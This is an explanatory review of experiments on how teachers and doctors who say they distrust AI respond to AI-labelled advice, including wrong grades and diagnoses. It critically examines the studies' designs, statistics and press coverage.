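# How AI advice influences experts who say they distrust it

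## What it means to distrust AI advice and still follow it

A teacher who believes that AI should not grade students' work might review an exercise that deserves 8 out of 10, see that an AI system has given it 5, and leave the 5 in place. This teacher is hypothetical, but in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers in Greece marks like this one.

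Schools, hospitals and courts increasingly use software that proposes a grade, a diagnosis or a ruling, which a trained person then approves or corrects. They rely on that person to catch the software's mistakes. Distrust of AI might make professionals better at this. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) trace professional distrust of formulas to the 1950s, when the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that statistical formulas predicted better than human experts and the experts did not believe him. To test whether such distrust changes how a professional uses a particular piece of advice, researchers have to separate what people say about a machine from what they do with its output.

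### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They treat reliance as behaviour. They connect the two with a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

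Each of these steps can fail to lead to the next. The teacher may believe that the grading software is crude, dislike it for that reason and intend to check every mark, but not do so when faced with sixty exercises on a Sunday evening. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and they name workload and the operator's self-confidence among the other influences on behaviour. They also describe the opposite case, in which operators trust an automatic system and intend to use it but don't have time to switch it on.

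Some researchers infer trust from behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 empirical papers on AI advice, describes a usage in which following advice counts as "demonstrated trust", as opposed to the "perceived trust" that people report in a questionnaire. If trust is only demonstrated trust, nobody can distrust a system and still follow it. The teacher who left the mark alone trusted the AI, whatever she says. This definition rules out any conflict between what she says and what she does, without showing how much her doubts mattered. Lee and See had already objected that behavioural definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of other influences on behaviour, such as the sixty exercises. Raees and Papangelis likewise reserve "trust" for a person's subjective perception and "reliance" for observable behaviour in each case.

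Researchers still don't fully agree on what "trust" means. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which Lee and See would class as an intention. But this paper too distinguishes trust from acting on the advice.

Stated distrust, then, is a low rating of an AI system's ability, fairness or acceptability that someone gives in answer to a question. These ratings can come apart. The teacher might think the software accurate and still object to a machine judging children, in which case her objection gives her no reason to suspect this particular 5. Her rating may also concern AI grading in general, while the decision in front of her concerns one exercise. (Lee and See use "distrust" more narrowly, for trust that falls short of what the system can actually do. A low opinion of a bad system is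 not distrust in their sense; it is good calibration.)

### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other available evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, connect it with two errors. A commission error is following a wrong prompt, as when the teacher enters the 5. An omission error is missing something the machine did not flag, as when the software fails to highlight a copied essay and a teacher who checks only the highlighted essays misses it. Lee and See describe a case that looks like an omission error. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. An experiment that only gives people a wrong score can produce commission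 errors but not omission errors.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one could have decided correctly without it. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting correct advice that would have improved the decision. Suppose a second teacher misreads the exercise, would have given it 5 on her own, sees the AI's 5 and enters 5. On what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this counts as over-reliance because she ended up agreeing with wrong advice. On the "appropriateness" view, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, it does not, because she would have made the same mistake without the advice.

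To tell the two teachers apart, a researcher needs to know what each would have done without the advice. The usual solution is a two-step design in which people decide, see the advice, and then decide again. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of it, and four (some of them with several experiments) showed the advice from the start. But the two-step design makes everyone think before seeing the advice, which many real workplaces do not. A separate group that never sees the advice avoids this problem, but it shows only how people do on average without help, not what any one person would have decided.

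Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it can give a mistaken idea of the causes and so lead to remedies, typically training or new procedures, that don't address some of them. It is safest to use the word only to describe behaviour. Someone who over-relies on a machine may trust it too much, be tired, or have no opinion of the machine at all.

### Aversion, appreciation and the weight of advice

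Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better. Their participants chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus, and some had first seen the model make mistakes. Logg and colleagues used the term algorithm appreciation for the opposite tendency, giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. They showed people identical numerical advice and said it came either from an algorithm or from other people.

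"Algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" sound like opposites, but a person could refuse to let a model make a decision and still move her own estimate well towards the model's. Logg and colleagues object that later authors cite Dietvorst and colleagues as showing a general dislike of algorithms, when they studied the effect of seeing an algorithm err. "Algorithm aversion" is now commonly used in a broader sense, to mean giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm.

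"Weight" has an exact meaning here. It is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say the teacher first writes down 8, then sees the AI's 5, and settles on 6.5. She has moved by −1.5 out of a possible −3, so the weight is 0.5. Had she kept her 8 the weight would be 0, and had she adopted the 5 it would be 1. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix. On that version, anyone who ignores the advice ends up dividing by zero.)

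The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it falls outside the range from 0 to 1 when someone overshoots the advice or moves away from it. Logg and colleagues reset values outside the range to its nearer end. The measure also doesn't show whether moving was a good idea. The teacher's 0.5 is over-reliance if the exercise deserves 8, since her final mark is then 1.5 points too low, but under-reliance if it deserves 5, since her mark is then 1.5 points too high.

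A low weight on a machine's advice is not by itself evidence of aversion to machines because, as Logg and colleagues point out, people generally discount advice from other people too. Testing for aversion requires comparing that weight with the weight the same advice gets when it is attributed to a person.

### Three questions that can have different answers

The claim that experts "distrust AI but follow it anyway" combines three separate questions. The first is whether people use advice differently when it is labeled as AI-generated (the label question). The second is whether wrong advice changes people's decisions, regardless of who is named as its source (the advice question). The third is whether people who report more distrust of AI follow its advice less (the attitude question).

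Here is an invented case in which the answers differ. Four hundred teachers grade an exercise that deserves 8. Half of them said beforehand that they distrust AI. All of them see a proposed mark of 5, and a coin toss decides whether the label names a colleague or an AI system, so that each combination has 100 teachers. A further group grades the exercise with no proposed mark and averages 8. The others finish, on average, as follows:

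| | Label names a colleague | Label names an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers who distrust AI | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Teachers who do not | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| All teachers | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The label makes no difference on average, with a final mark of 6.5 either way. The advice does make a difference, since the wrong mark lowers the student's result by 1.5 points whoever supposedly gave it. This may have nothing to do with advisers. Anchoring, the pull of a number or answer seen beforehand on a later judgement, could produce the same drop if the 5 were just a stray figure on the page. The distrustful teachers follow the AI's mark less, finishing at 7.0 against 6.0 for the other teachers, but their marks are still a full point too low. Distrust can therefore go with less reliance on AI even when distrustful people let part of its error stand.

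In the left-hand column, the teachers who distrust AI also resist the colleague's mark, and by a wider margin. Perhaps they are independent graders, and their opinion of AI has little to do with it. A coin toss assigned the labels but not the teachers' attitudes, so those who distrust AI may also differ from other teachers in experience, confidence or stubbornness.

A stricter version of the claim is that people who say they distrust AI defer to a score more because it comes from an AI. Neither the overall effect of the AI label nor the right-hand column can establish this. In the table, the label has no average effect, yet it lowers the distrustful teachers' marks by half a point and raises the other teachers' marks by the same amount. The strict claim is true of the distrustful teachers, but a researcher who looked only at the bottom row would miss it. Conversely, a study might find that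 the label increases deference overall, but only among people who like AI.

The strict claim requires a test of whether the label effect varies with stated attitude, which statisticians call a test of interaction. In the example, the label effect is −0.5 among the distrustful and +0.5 among the rest, and the test assesses whether chance could plausibly explain that one-point gap. Finding a clear effect in one group and no clear effect in the other is not enough, because the difference between the groups may itself be noise. With four equal groups, the standard error of the gap is twice that of the overall label effect, so detecting a gap takes four times as many people as detecting an overall label effect of the same size. The researcher should also ask about attitudes before anyone sees the label, since people may adjust their opinion of AI to fit what they have just done, though asking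 first may make them more guarded.

### Which design answers which question

A label experiment gives everyone the same advice and randomly varies only its stated source. This shows whether the stated source changes how people respond to the advice. The experiment cannot show how much the advice influenced people unless it also records their estimates before they see the advice or includes a group that receives none. If all the advice is correct, it also cannot show over-reliance.

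To test how advice affects decisions, researchers can randomly give some people wrong advice and others right advice or none. If they always attribute the advice to an AI system, they can measure how much harm wrong AI advice does, but they can't tell whether wrong advice from a colleague would do as much.

To find out whether experts who say they distrust AI advice still follow it, a study must measure stated distrust and reliance in the same people and compare them person by person. Group averages are not enough, because a sample of doctors may rate AI low on average and accept much of its wrong advice even if most of that acceptance comes from the minority who rate it highly. A person-by-person comparison rules this out, but it is still a correlation and has the same problem with independent graders. Testing the strict claim requires both random labels and a record of every participant's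 attitude.

Surveys and interviews record what professionals say about AI, so a low rating shows only stated distrust. Records from real use show what professionals did, but often include no measure of their attitudes. Unless someone has independently established the right answer, it is also unclear whether accepting a recommendation was good judgement or a missed error.

Whom a study recruits also matters, because over-reliance requires that the person could have decided correctly without the AI. A radiologist who accepts a wrong reading of an X-ray could probably have read the image correctly alone, while a crowd worker may have had no better basis for judging it. Domain experts, meaning people trained and working in the field to which the decision belongs, are scarce in this literature. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 papers relied on lay people or online crowd workers.

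## A randomised test of the AI label with 1,339 teachers

Most experiments on AI advice recruit lay people, but Goulas and colleagues recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a wrong mark on a student's exercise, which a computer randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI grading system. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, Dolan (2026) presented the result as a contradiction between what teachers say about AI and what they do. The label did have an effect for at least one kind of error, but it is much less clear whether distrust had anything to do with it.

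### One exercise and one suggested mark

The researchers invited teachers through school e-mail lists, regional school boards and professional forums, and gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. Teachers first answered questions about their background and confidence with technology, then marked an exercise that measured how generously they graded. They then marked the main exercise, which was in their own subject. It had five parts and came with a checklist stating which parts the student had got right and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10.

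The suggested grade of 5 was always wrong by three points. For 677 teachers, the checklist showed four of the five parts correct, so the work deserved an 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the other 662, it showed only one part correct, so the work deserved a 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. To keep the errors realistic, the researchers built the exercises with a focus group that included three educators, and compared the errors with ones ChatGPT-4o made when they asked it to grade.

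Each teacher then entered a mark. The main outcome, which Goulas and colleagues call the grading fairness gap, is the distance between that mark and the fair one, in either direction:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

If a teacher sees the harsh 5 on work that deserves 8 and enters 6, her gap is 2. It would be 3 if she had kept the 5, and 0 if she had entered 8. But a teacher who enters 10 also has a gap of 2, although he has hardly deferred to the harsh mark. Goulas and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis keeping the sign of the difference, and again excluding marks above the fair one. The results held both times, so the effect they report under harsh errors comes from lower marks.

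### The effect of the label

| Error in the suggested mark | Mean gap, colleague label | Mean gap, AI label | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 | 0.104 to 0.496 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 | −0.627 to 0.412 |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they believed that an AI had given it. The adjusted difference comes from a regression that controls for the teacher's county, subject, age, education, experience and earlier generosity, among other things. A difference of 0.3 could arise if the AI label made one teacher in ten keep the suggested 5 instead of entering 8, and had no effect on the others. It could also arise if many teachers each moved a little less from the suggested mark. The average difference doesn't distinguish these cases, so it does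 not by itself support the statement in *AI blind spot*, a Monash Business School press release, that the label "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction".

The paper's headline figure is that the gap was 22% larger under the AI label. This is the adjusted difference divided by the mean gap under the colleague label (0.300 / 1.384). The raw means differ by only 0.200, or about 14%. A regression that adjusts for county and subject but not for the teachers' personal characteristics gives 0.264, or 19%. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so one would expect adjustment mainly to sharpen the estimate, and here it raised the raw difference by half. That can happen by chance, if the teachers who drew the AI label were the sort who would have marked a little more accurately anyway. It does mean that "22%" sounds more exact than it is. The 95% interval runs from roughly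 8% to 36%. (The paper's prose also gives slightly different figures from its table, such as 0.302 for the adjusted difference, but nothing turns on them.)

Under lenient errors the estimate is slightly negative and the interval is more than two and a half times as wide. It includes an increase of 0.3, the effect the label had under harsh errors, and a decrease twice that size. The abstract correctly calls the two lenient gaps "statistically indistinguishable". Elsewhere the paper says that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well", a stronger claim that these data can't support. The label might have a large effect under lenient errors that this experiment couldn't detect.

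This weakens the paper's main theoretical claim, that deference to AI depends on the direction of its error. Supporting that claim requires comparing the two label effects with each other. Goulas and colleagues did this in a combined model and report a statistically significant difference, which is a little surprising given the intervals in the table. The two effects differ by 0.41, and if the two sets of teachers are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.28, too large for significance at the usual level. A combined model can legitimately give a different answer, because it estimates the adjustments jointly and allows for similarities among teachers in the same county. Still, the evidence for a difference between harsh and lenient errors looks weaker than the evidence for the effect under harsh errors.

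It would help to know that the researchers had planned to separate the two. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, registered the trial a few days before it was due to start. The public entry plans for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and gives the main outcome as how close the teachers' marks come to the first grader's. It speaks of "different hypothetical scenarios" but mentions neither harsh and lenient errors nor the fairness gap. (The registry keeps part of the entry private, and the missing detail may be there.)

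The change of outcome matters little, because for any mark between 5 and 8, being closer to the suggestion means being further from the fair mark. Splitting the results by the direction of the error matters more. Averaged over both kinds of error, the AI label moved teachers' marks only about 0.1 points closer to the suggested 5, with a standard error of around 0.14 on the same rough calculation, so a simple comparison of the two registered groups would probably have found no clear effect.

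The experiment tested the effect of the AI label, but it can't show how much the suggested marks influenced teachers, because no group marked the exercise without a suggestion. Teachers who saw a colleague's harsh mark of 5 ended an average of 1.384 points from the fair mark of 8, even with the checklist in front of them. Without a suggestion, they probably would not all have entered 8 either. On the first exercise, their marks had a standard deviation of more than two points, though the exercise differed by subject. The paper says that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested mark, and cites clusters of marks at the "benchmark" grade. But elsewhere in the paper the benchmark is the fair grade, and clusters there would show teachers correcting the error.

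### What the teachers said about AI

At the end of the survey, teachers rated AI grading in general on a scale from −5 to +5. Their ratings averaged 0.03 for the belief that AI can grade fairly, −1.03 for willingness to let AI grade, and −1.33 for the ethical acceptability of doing so.

These are lukewarm ratings, and the one on fairness is neutral. They also vary a great deal from teacher to teacher, with standard deviations of about 3. If the willingness ratings follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, more than a third of the teachers were on the positive side. Nor were these people strangers to the technology: 48% said that they used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, while 26% had never tried them. (In an op-ed for the Greek newspaper To Vima, Goulas gives almost the reverse, with nearly half of Greek teachers never using generative AI for lessons and about 13% using it weekly.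 He doesn't name the survey, which may be a different one.)

Of the reservations teachers wrote in a comment box, three in four concerned moral blind spots, such as whether AI would have information about a student's illness or abusive home, and one in four concerned technical limits. One teacher called AI "fair and accurate in science subjects" but objected to its use in the humanities. Someone with this view has no particular reason to doubt an AI's arithmetic on a five-part science exercise, and could accept its mark without much contradiction.

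Megalokonomou, one of the paper's three authors, described the results to Dolan as a gap between what teachers said about AI and how they behaved. She added, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way." Testing that claim would require comparing each teacher's distrust with their deference, but the article's subgroup comparisons divide teachers by characteristics such as age, education and subject, not by their opinion of AI grading. The article shows only that a group of teachers with a low average opinion of AI grading also deferred, on average, somewhat more to a harsh mark when it had an AI label. The teachers who like AI could account for all of that extra deference, so distrust could still make the individual teachers who feel it more vigilant.

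Goulas writes in To Vima that teachers are too tolerant of mistakes "from a system they consider objective". If so, teachers defer because they think well of the system in at least one respect, which is hard to reconcile with his co-author's explanation.

Goulas and colleagues have deposited the anonymised data for each participant, so others can check whether the distrustful teachers deferred less. Such a check would be limited because the study asked the general questions about AI last, to avoid overburdening teachers early on. By then, half of the teachers had just seen an AI system supposedly make a three-point error on a simple exercise, which may have lowered their opinion of AI grading. Other teachers may have adjusted their opinion to fit the mark they had just entered.

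### Did teachers defer because the AI seemed competent?

The paper offers an explanation for the label effect. Straight after entering their mark, teachers rated the first grader, whether colleague or AI, on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of the label into a part that runs through one of these ratings and a remainder. The first part is called the indirect effect. For ability, it is a product of two numbers:

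indirect effect = (effect of the AI label on rated ability) × (change in the gap for each extra point of rated ability)

If the AI label raises rated ability by 1 point, and each extra point is associated with a 0.2-point wider gap, the indirect effect is +0.2. It would be −0.2 if the label lowered rated ability by 1 point.

Under harsh errors, the indirect effect through ability was +0.218 (95% interval 0.106 to 0.329). The paper interprets this to mean that teachers left the AI's harsh mark in place because they saw the AI as more competent than a colleague. But the paper also says that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI under both harsh and lenient errors, which conflicts with that interpretation. The indirect effect is the AI label's effect on rated ability multiplied by the effect of rated ability on the error that teachers left in the mark. If the label lowered rated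 ability, the first effect is negative, and the product can be positive only if the second is negative too. That would mean that teachers who thought the grader more able left a smaller error, which is the opposite of the paper's explanation.

The paper tries to reconcile the two by pointing out that the AI's deficit in rated ability was smaller when the errors were harsh, as if harshness were a sign of competence. But the AI was still rated less able than an equally harsh colleague.

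The main text reports only the products, not how much less able teachers rated the AI, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Under lenient errors, teachers rated the AI's ability about 2 points below the colleague's. According to the paper, harsh errors changed only the colleague's ratings and left the AI's much the same. The mean ability rating across both labels was 1.033 under lenient errors and 0.670 under harsh ones. If the colleague's half of the sample accounts for that whole drop, the colleague's rating fell by about 0.7, which leaves the AI about 1.3 points behind under harsh errors. For the indirect effect to be +0.218, each extra point of rated ability would have to go with a gap about 0.17 points *narrower*.

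This could come about simply because some teachers are generous, both to students and to graders. A generous mark is closer to the fair one when the work deserves 8 and further from it when the work deserves 2, so high ratings of the grader would go with small gaps in the first case and large gaps in the second. Because teachers rate the AI lower in both cases, the indirect effect would then be positive under harsh errors and negative under lenient ones, which is the published pattern (+0.218 and −0.285 for ability). The analysis does adjust for the mark that each teacher gave on the first exercise, but a single mark captures generosity only in part. This account is conjecture, and it could be confirmed or refuted with the two numbers that are multiplied to give each indirect effect, but the competence explanation is inconsistent as the paper states it.

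The ratings also suggest another explanation for the label effect. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". But if teachers rated the AI the same whether it was strict or generous, strictness did not improve their opinion of it. They did think less of a colleague who was harsh. Perhaps teachers were more willing to overrule a colleague who seemed unkind, and treated the AI's mark as they would have treated one with no source. The gap would then be wider under the AI label even if teachers did not especially defer to AI. The experiment would have needed a third group, shown the 5 with no source, to separate the two explanations.

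There are other reasons not to rely on the mediation analysis. Goulas and colleagues call its results suggestive because teachers rated the grader after seeing the label. They also gave the ratings after marking, and the news site Silicon Canals notes that this gives teachers who kept the suggested 5 a motive to think well of whoever proposed it. The five ratings overlap heavily, so they may largely express one overall opinion of the grader. Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the label effect to ability and 47% to responsibility. These shares add up to 120% because the analysis takes each rating separately, so they overlap. The percentages are also slightly too high, because the paper divides by 0.300, while the direct and indirect effects in its mediation table add up to about 0.34.

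### Which teachers deferred more

When the errors were harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.463 points among teachers younger than 51 and by 0.442 among those with a master's degree or doctorate. It widened the gap by 0.533 points among humanities teachers and by 0.486 among teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly. The effect was small and not clearly different from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower.

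Monash Business School reports that young, postgraduate and tech-confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, and Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning". The paper is more careful. It notes that the confidence intervals overlap for some of these comparisons, age among them, and asks readers to interpret the differences cautiously. (Overlapping intervals don't by themselves rule out a real difference.)

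The researchers examined at least nine characteristics, and with that many comparisons a few differences are likely to appear by chance.

 

Age appeared to matter but teaching experience did not, which is odd because older teachers usually have more experience. The median self-rating for technological literacy was 4 out of 5, so the less confident half probably includes many teachers who considered themselves quite capable. To explain the result for humanities teachers, the paper suggests that people rely on algorithms more where the criteria are ambiguous. But the checklist removed the ambiguity in every subject, and each subject had its own exercise, so something about the humanities exercises could equally explain the difference.

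If the result for tech-confident teachers is real, though, it would count against the claim that distrust made teachers less vigilant. If people at ease with technology also tend to trust AI, then the teachers with more trust were the ones who followed the harsh AI mark, as one would expect. The researchers asked about technological literacy before anyone saw the exercise, so the marking cannot have influenced the answers. But being good with technology is not the same as trusting an AI to grade, and a teacher who knows these tools well may know where they fail.

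### An easy task with nothing at stake

Goulas and colleagues deliberately made the fair mark easy to work out, so that a difference between the labels would be more likely to reflect reluctance to overrule the source than difficulty in judging the work. As a result, the task resembles real grading only slightly. A teacher with a pile of essays has no checklist and has to find the error before deciding whether to correct it. They acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on AI or more on their own judgement. The difference in schools could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.3 points.

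The checklist also leaves some room for disagreement about the fair mark. A score of 8 assumes that the five parts count equally, but a teacher who thinks the student missed the most important part might honestly give a 7. Goulas and colleagues moved the fair mark up and down by one point and found similar results.

The teachers' answers had no consequences, since the student was hypothetical and the charity received its €0.50 however carelessly they marked. The median teacher finished all 21 questions in 7.2 minutes. Carelessness might explain why the gaps were so large under both labels. It would not by itself explain why the gaps differed, because the labels were assigned at random, but teachers in a hurry may rely more on cues such as a label than they would when grading a real student.

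Each teacher marked only one exercise with a suggestion, and the suggestion was always 5. Real users see many marks from the same system and can learn how often it errs. In *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?*, the same researchers (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) plan a later trial that will show teachers AI recommendations of varying strictness. It could also provide stronger evidence on the contrast between harsh and lenient errors.

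The teachers all worked in Greece, and they were older than the country's teachers overall (49 on average, against 40) and more likely to hold a doctorate (8%, against about 2%). The experiment also did not observe anyone using an AI system. Some press coverage ignored these limits. In Monash Business School's release, Megalokonomou says that the same dynamic "could apply" when teachers use AI for lesson planning or feedback, but the education news site EducationHQ quotes her without the conditional, as saying that teachers "are deferring to AI outputs without sufficiently questioning them".

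The paper's conclusion overstates the study's novelty by calling it the first experimental evidence on experts' ability to oversee and correct algorithmic input. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), which Goulas and colleagues cite, had already reported an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, in part because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The introduction by Goulas and colleagues claims more narrowly that the study is the first to test whether teachers can spot and correct wrong grades with an AI label, which may well be true. But a 2021 experiment had already put random labels on wrong advice to professionals, in that case doctors reading chest X-rays.

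## Label experiments with doctors, cadets, civil servants and auditors

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each doctor reviewed eight patient cases online. Each case included a short history, an X-ray in a viewer with the usual tools for enlarging and adjusting the image, and written findings with a proposed diagnosis. Six of the eight diagnoses were right, and a computer randomly chose which two cases came with wrong advice.

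Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as having a performance record "on par with experts in the field". Each doctor saw only one of the names across all eight cases, so none could compare the two.

### Lower ratings, similar decisions

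For each case, the doctors rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the findings, how useful they found them, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. Gaube and colleagues averaged the four ratings. Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower under the AI label, with a standard error of 0.15. The other physicians rated it 0.22 points lower, which could easily be due to chance. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion, but they analysed the two groups separately, and the difference between 0.53 and 0.22 could also be due to chance.

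The label had no clear effect on the diagnoses in either group. Wrong advice had a large one:

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 27.54% | 41.73% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28.26% | 17.32% |
| Share of wrong diagnoses accepted (calculated) | about 50% | about 62% |
| Accuracy with right advice minus accuracy with wrong advice | 40.10 points | 37.53 points |

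The calculated row follows from the two above it. Each doctor saw two wrong diagnoses, so the 44.2% of radiologists who neither accepted both nor rejected both must have accepted one. (Gaube and colleagues give the last row as "40.10%" and "37.53%" better performance. These only fit the other figures if they are percentage points.)

As a group, radiologists rated advice lower when it had an AI label, but they accepted about as much of it. The Greek teachers, by contrast, did change their marks with the label when the error was harsh. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment distrusted AI and still followed its mistakes, but they also followed Dr. Johnson's mistakes, so the experiment gives no reason to think that AI was the problem.

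Gaube and colleagues suggest that the half-point difference may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, that the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists really thought, or that the radiologists gave the answer they considered proper. The first explanation is the most natural. A radiologist can express slight doubt by choosing 5 instead of 6, but she has to either accept or reject a diagnosis. Half a point less confidence in the source will change her decision only if she would have been close to rejecting the same diagnosis from Dr. Johnson.

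The experiment would also probably have missed a label effect of several percentage points on how often radiologists caught a wrong diagnosis. They judged only about 140 wrong diagnoses under each label and accepted half of them, so the margin of error on the difference between labels is roughly 12 points either way.

Gaube and colleagues also defined "accuracy" unusually, counting doctors as right if they agreed with correct advice or disagreed with wrong advice. A radiologist who rejected a wrong diagnosis and wrote down a different wrong one still counted as right. One who accepted a wrong diagnosis "with slight modification" counted as wrong, even if the modification improved it. The measure therefore shows whether doctors accepted the advice, and only roughly whether they diagnosed correctly.

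The 40-point gap also combines the benefit of right advice with the harm from wrong advice, and the two can't be separated because no group read the X-rays without advice. Gaube and colleagues deliberately included cases with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss them. Some doctors would have missed these on their own, so part of the 50% does not count as over-reliance on the stricter view.

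The doctors seemed to sense that something was wrong. They rated wrong advice lower than right advice, radiologists by a full point, and both groups were less confident in their inaccurate diagnoses. None of the characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, including attitude towards AI, predicted which doctors accepted both wrong diagnoses.

### When all the advice is correct

Two years later, much the same team collected new data with the same X-rays and the same two names, but this time all the diagnostic advice was correct. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. In half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on.

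Gaube and colleagues write in their discussion that they found no convincing evidence of either algorithm appreciation or algorithm aversion in the physicians' ratings. The estimated difference between ratings of AI and human advice is 0.03 points on the 7-point scale (p = 0.77). Radiologists rated AI advice 0.02 points higher than human advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower. According to the abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher, but the results do not support this.

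The label did affect the diagnoses. For X-rays without arrows, the odds of a correct diagnosis across both groups were about twice as high under the AI label (odds ratio 2.10, 95% interval 1.22 to 3.59). For X-rays with arrows, multiplying the statistical model's two relevant estimates gives a ratio of about 1.2, though the difference between the two ratios could be chance. The effects are modest, at 3.15 percentage points for radiologists and 4.22 for the others, and neither is statistically clear on its own.

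The 2021 experiment found lower ratings for advice labelled as AI but no clear difference in decisions. The 2023 experiment found no difference in ratings but more agreement with advice labelled as AI. Ratings did not predict the label's effect on behaviour in either experiment.

Because all the advice was correct, the AI label would have raised doctors' accuracy whether it made them less critical of the advice or made them look more carefully. The higher accuracy therefore does not mean that the label improved anyone's judgement. Radiologists were also 0.32 points more confident in their diagnosis when the advice had an AI label, which fits either explanation.

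To explain why the radiologists' lower rating of AI disappeared in the second experiment, Gaube and colleagues compared the only cases that both experiments shared, those with correct advice and no arrows. The average rating of human advice was 5.28 in the first experiment and 5.26 in the second, while the average for AI advice rose from 4.96 to 5.28. The first group of doctors also saw two wrong diagnoses, so Gaube and colleagues suggest that people forgive a human's errors more readily than an AI's. Dietvorst and colleagues had found the same effect with forecasts.

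This guess is reasonable, but the doctors being compared were recruited two years apart, not randomly assigned to groups. The doctors in the first experiment also received no feedback, so an error could lower their opinion of CHEST-AI only if they noticed it, and radiologists accepted half of the errors. An experiment that randomly varied the number of wrong diagnoses under each label would show whether the guess is right.

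### An AI prediction compared with a familiar test

For a doctor, the alternative to an AI tool may be an ordinary test rather than a colleague's opinion. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, compared AI with an ordinary test among 372 physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's primary care clinics. The invitation mentioned infections but not AI.

The physicians read about six invented patients, all women aged 22 to 35 with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, they estimated the probability of an infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a randomly assigned positive or negative result and answered again. For 193 physicians, the result came from a dipstick, a urine test strip they use routinely. For the other 179, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicts the laboratory result from the patient's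 records and the current dipstick result.

Huang and colleagues gave both sources the same accuracy. They told physicians that each gives a positive result for 80% of patients who have an infection and a negative result for 60% of patients who do not. A positive result is therefore twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (0.8 / 0.4), and a negative result is a third as likely (0.2 / 0.6). By Bayes' rule, the physician should multiply the odds of infection by these numbers:

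new odds = old odds × 2 after a positive result

new odds = old odds × 1/3 after a negative result

A physician who starts at 50% should go up to 67% after a positive result and down to 25% after a negative one, so the negative result should change the estimate more.

On average, physicians changed their estimate by 18.48 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 41%, or 7.63 points, less after an AI result. Much of the difference came from physicians who barely used the AI. Among those who saw AI results, 34.1% moved their estimate by less than three points in most cases, compared with 6.7% of those who saw dipstick results.

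Huang and colleagues also estimated how much weight physicians gave to each kind of result. Applied to a physician who starts at 50%, their estimates work out as follows:

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Typical response to the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Typical response to the AI | 65% | 35% |

Physicians used the dipstick almost exactly as they should. With the AI, they shifted their estimates about 15 points in either direction, as if positive and negative results were equally informative. When Huang and colleagues left out the physicians who mostly ignored the AI, the rest still gave too little weight to its negative results, though they gave its positive results at least as much weight as the dipstick's.

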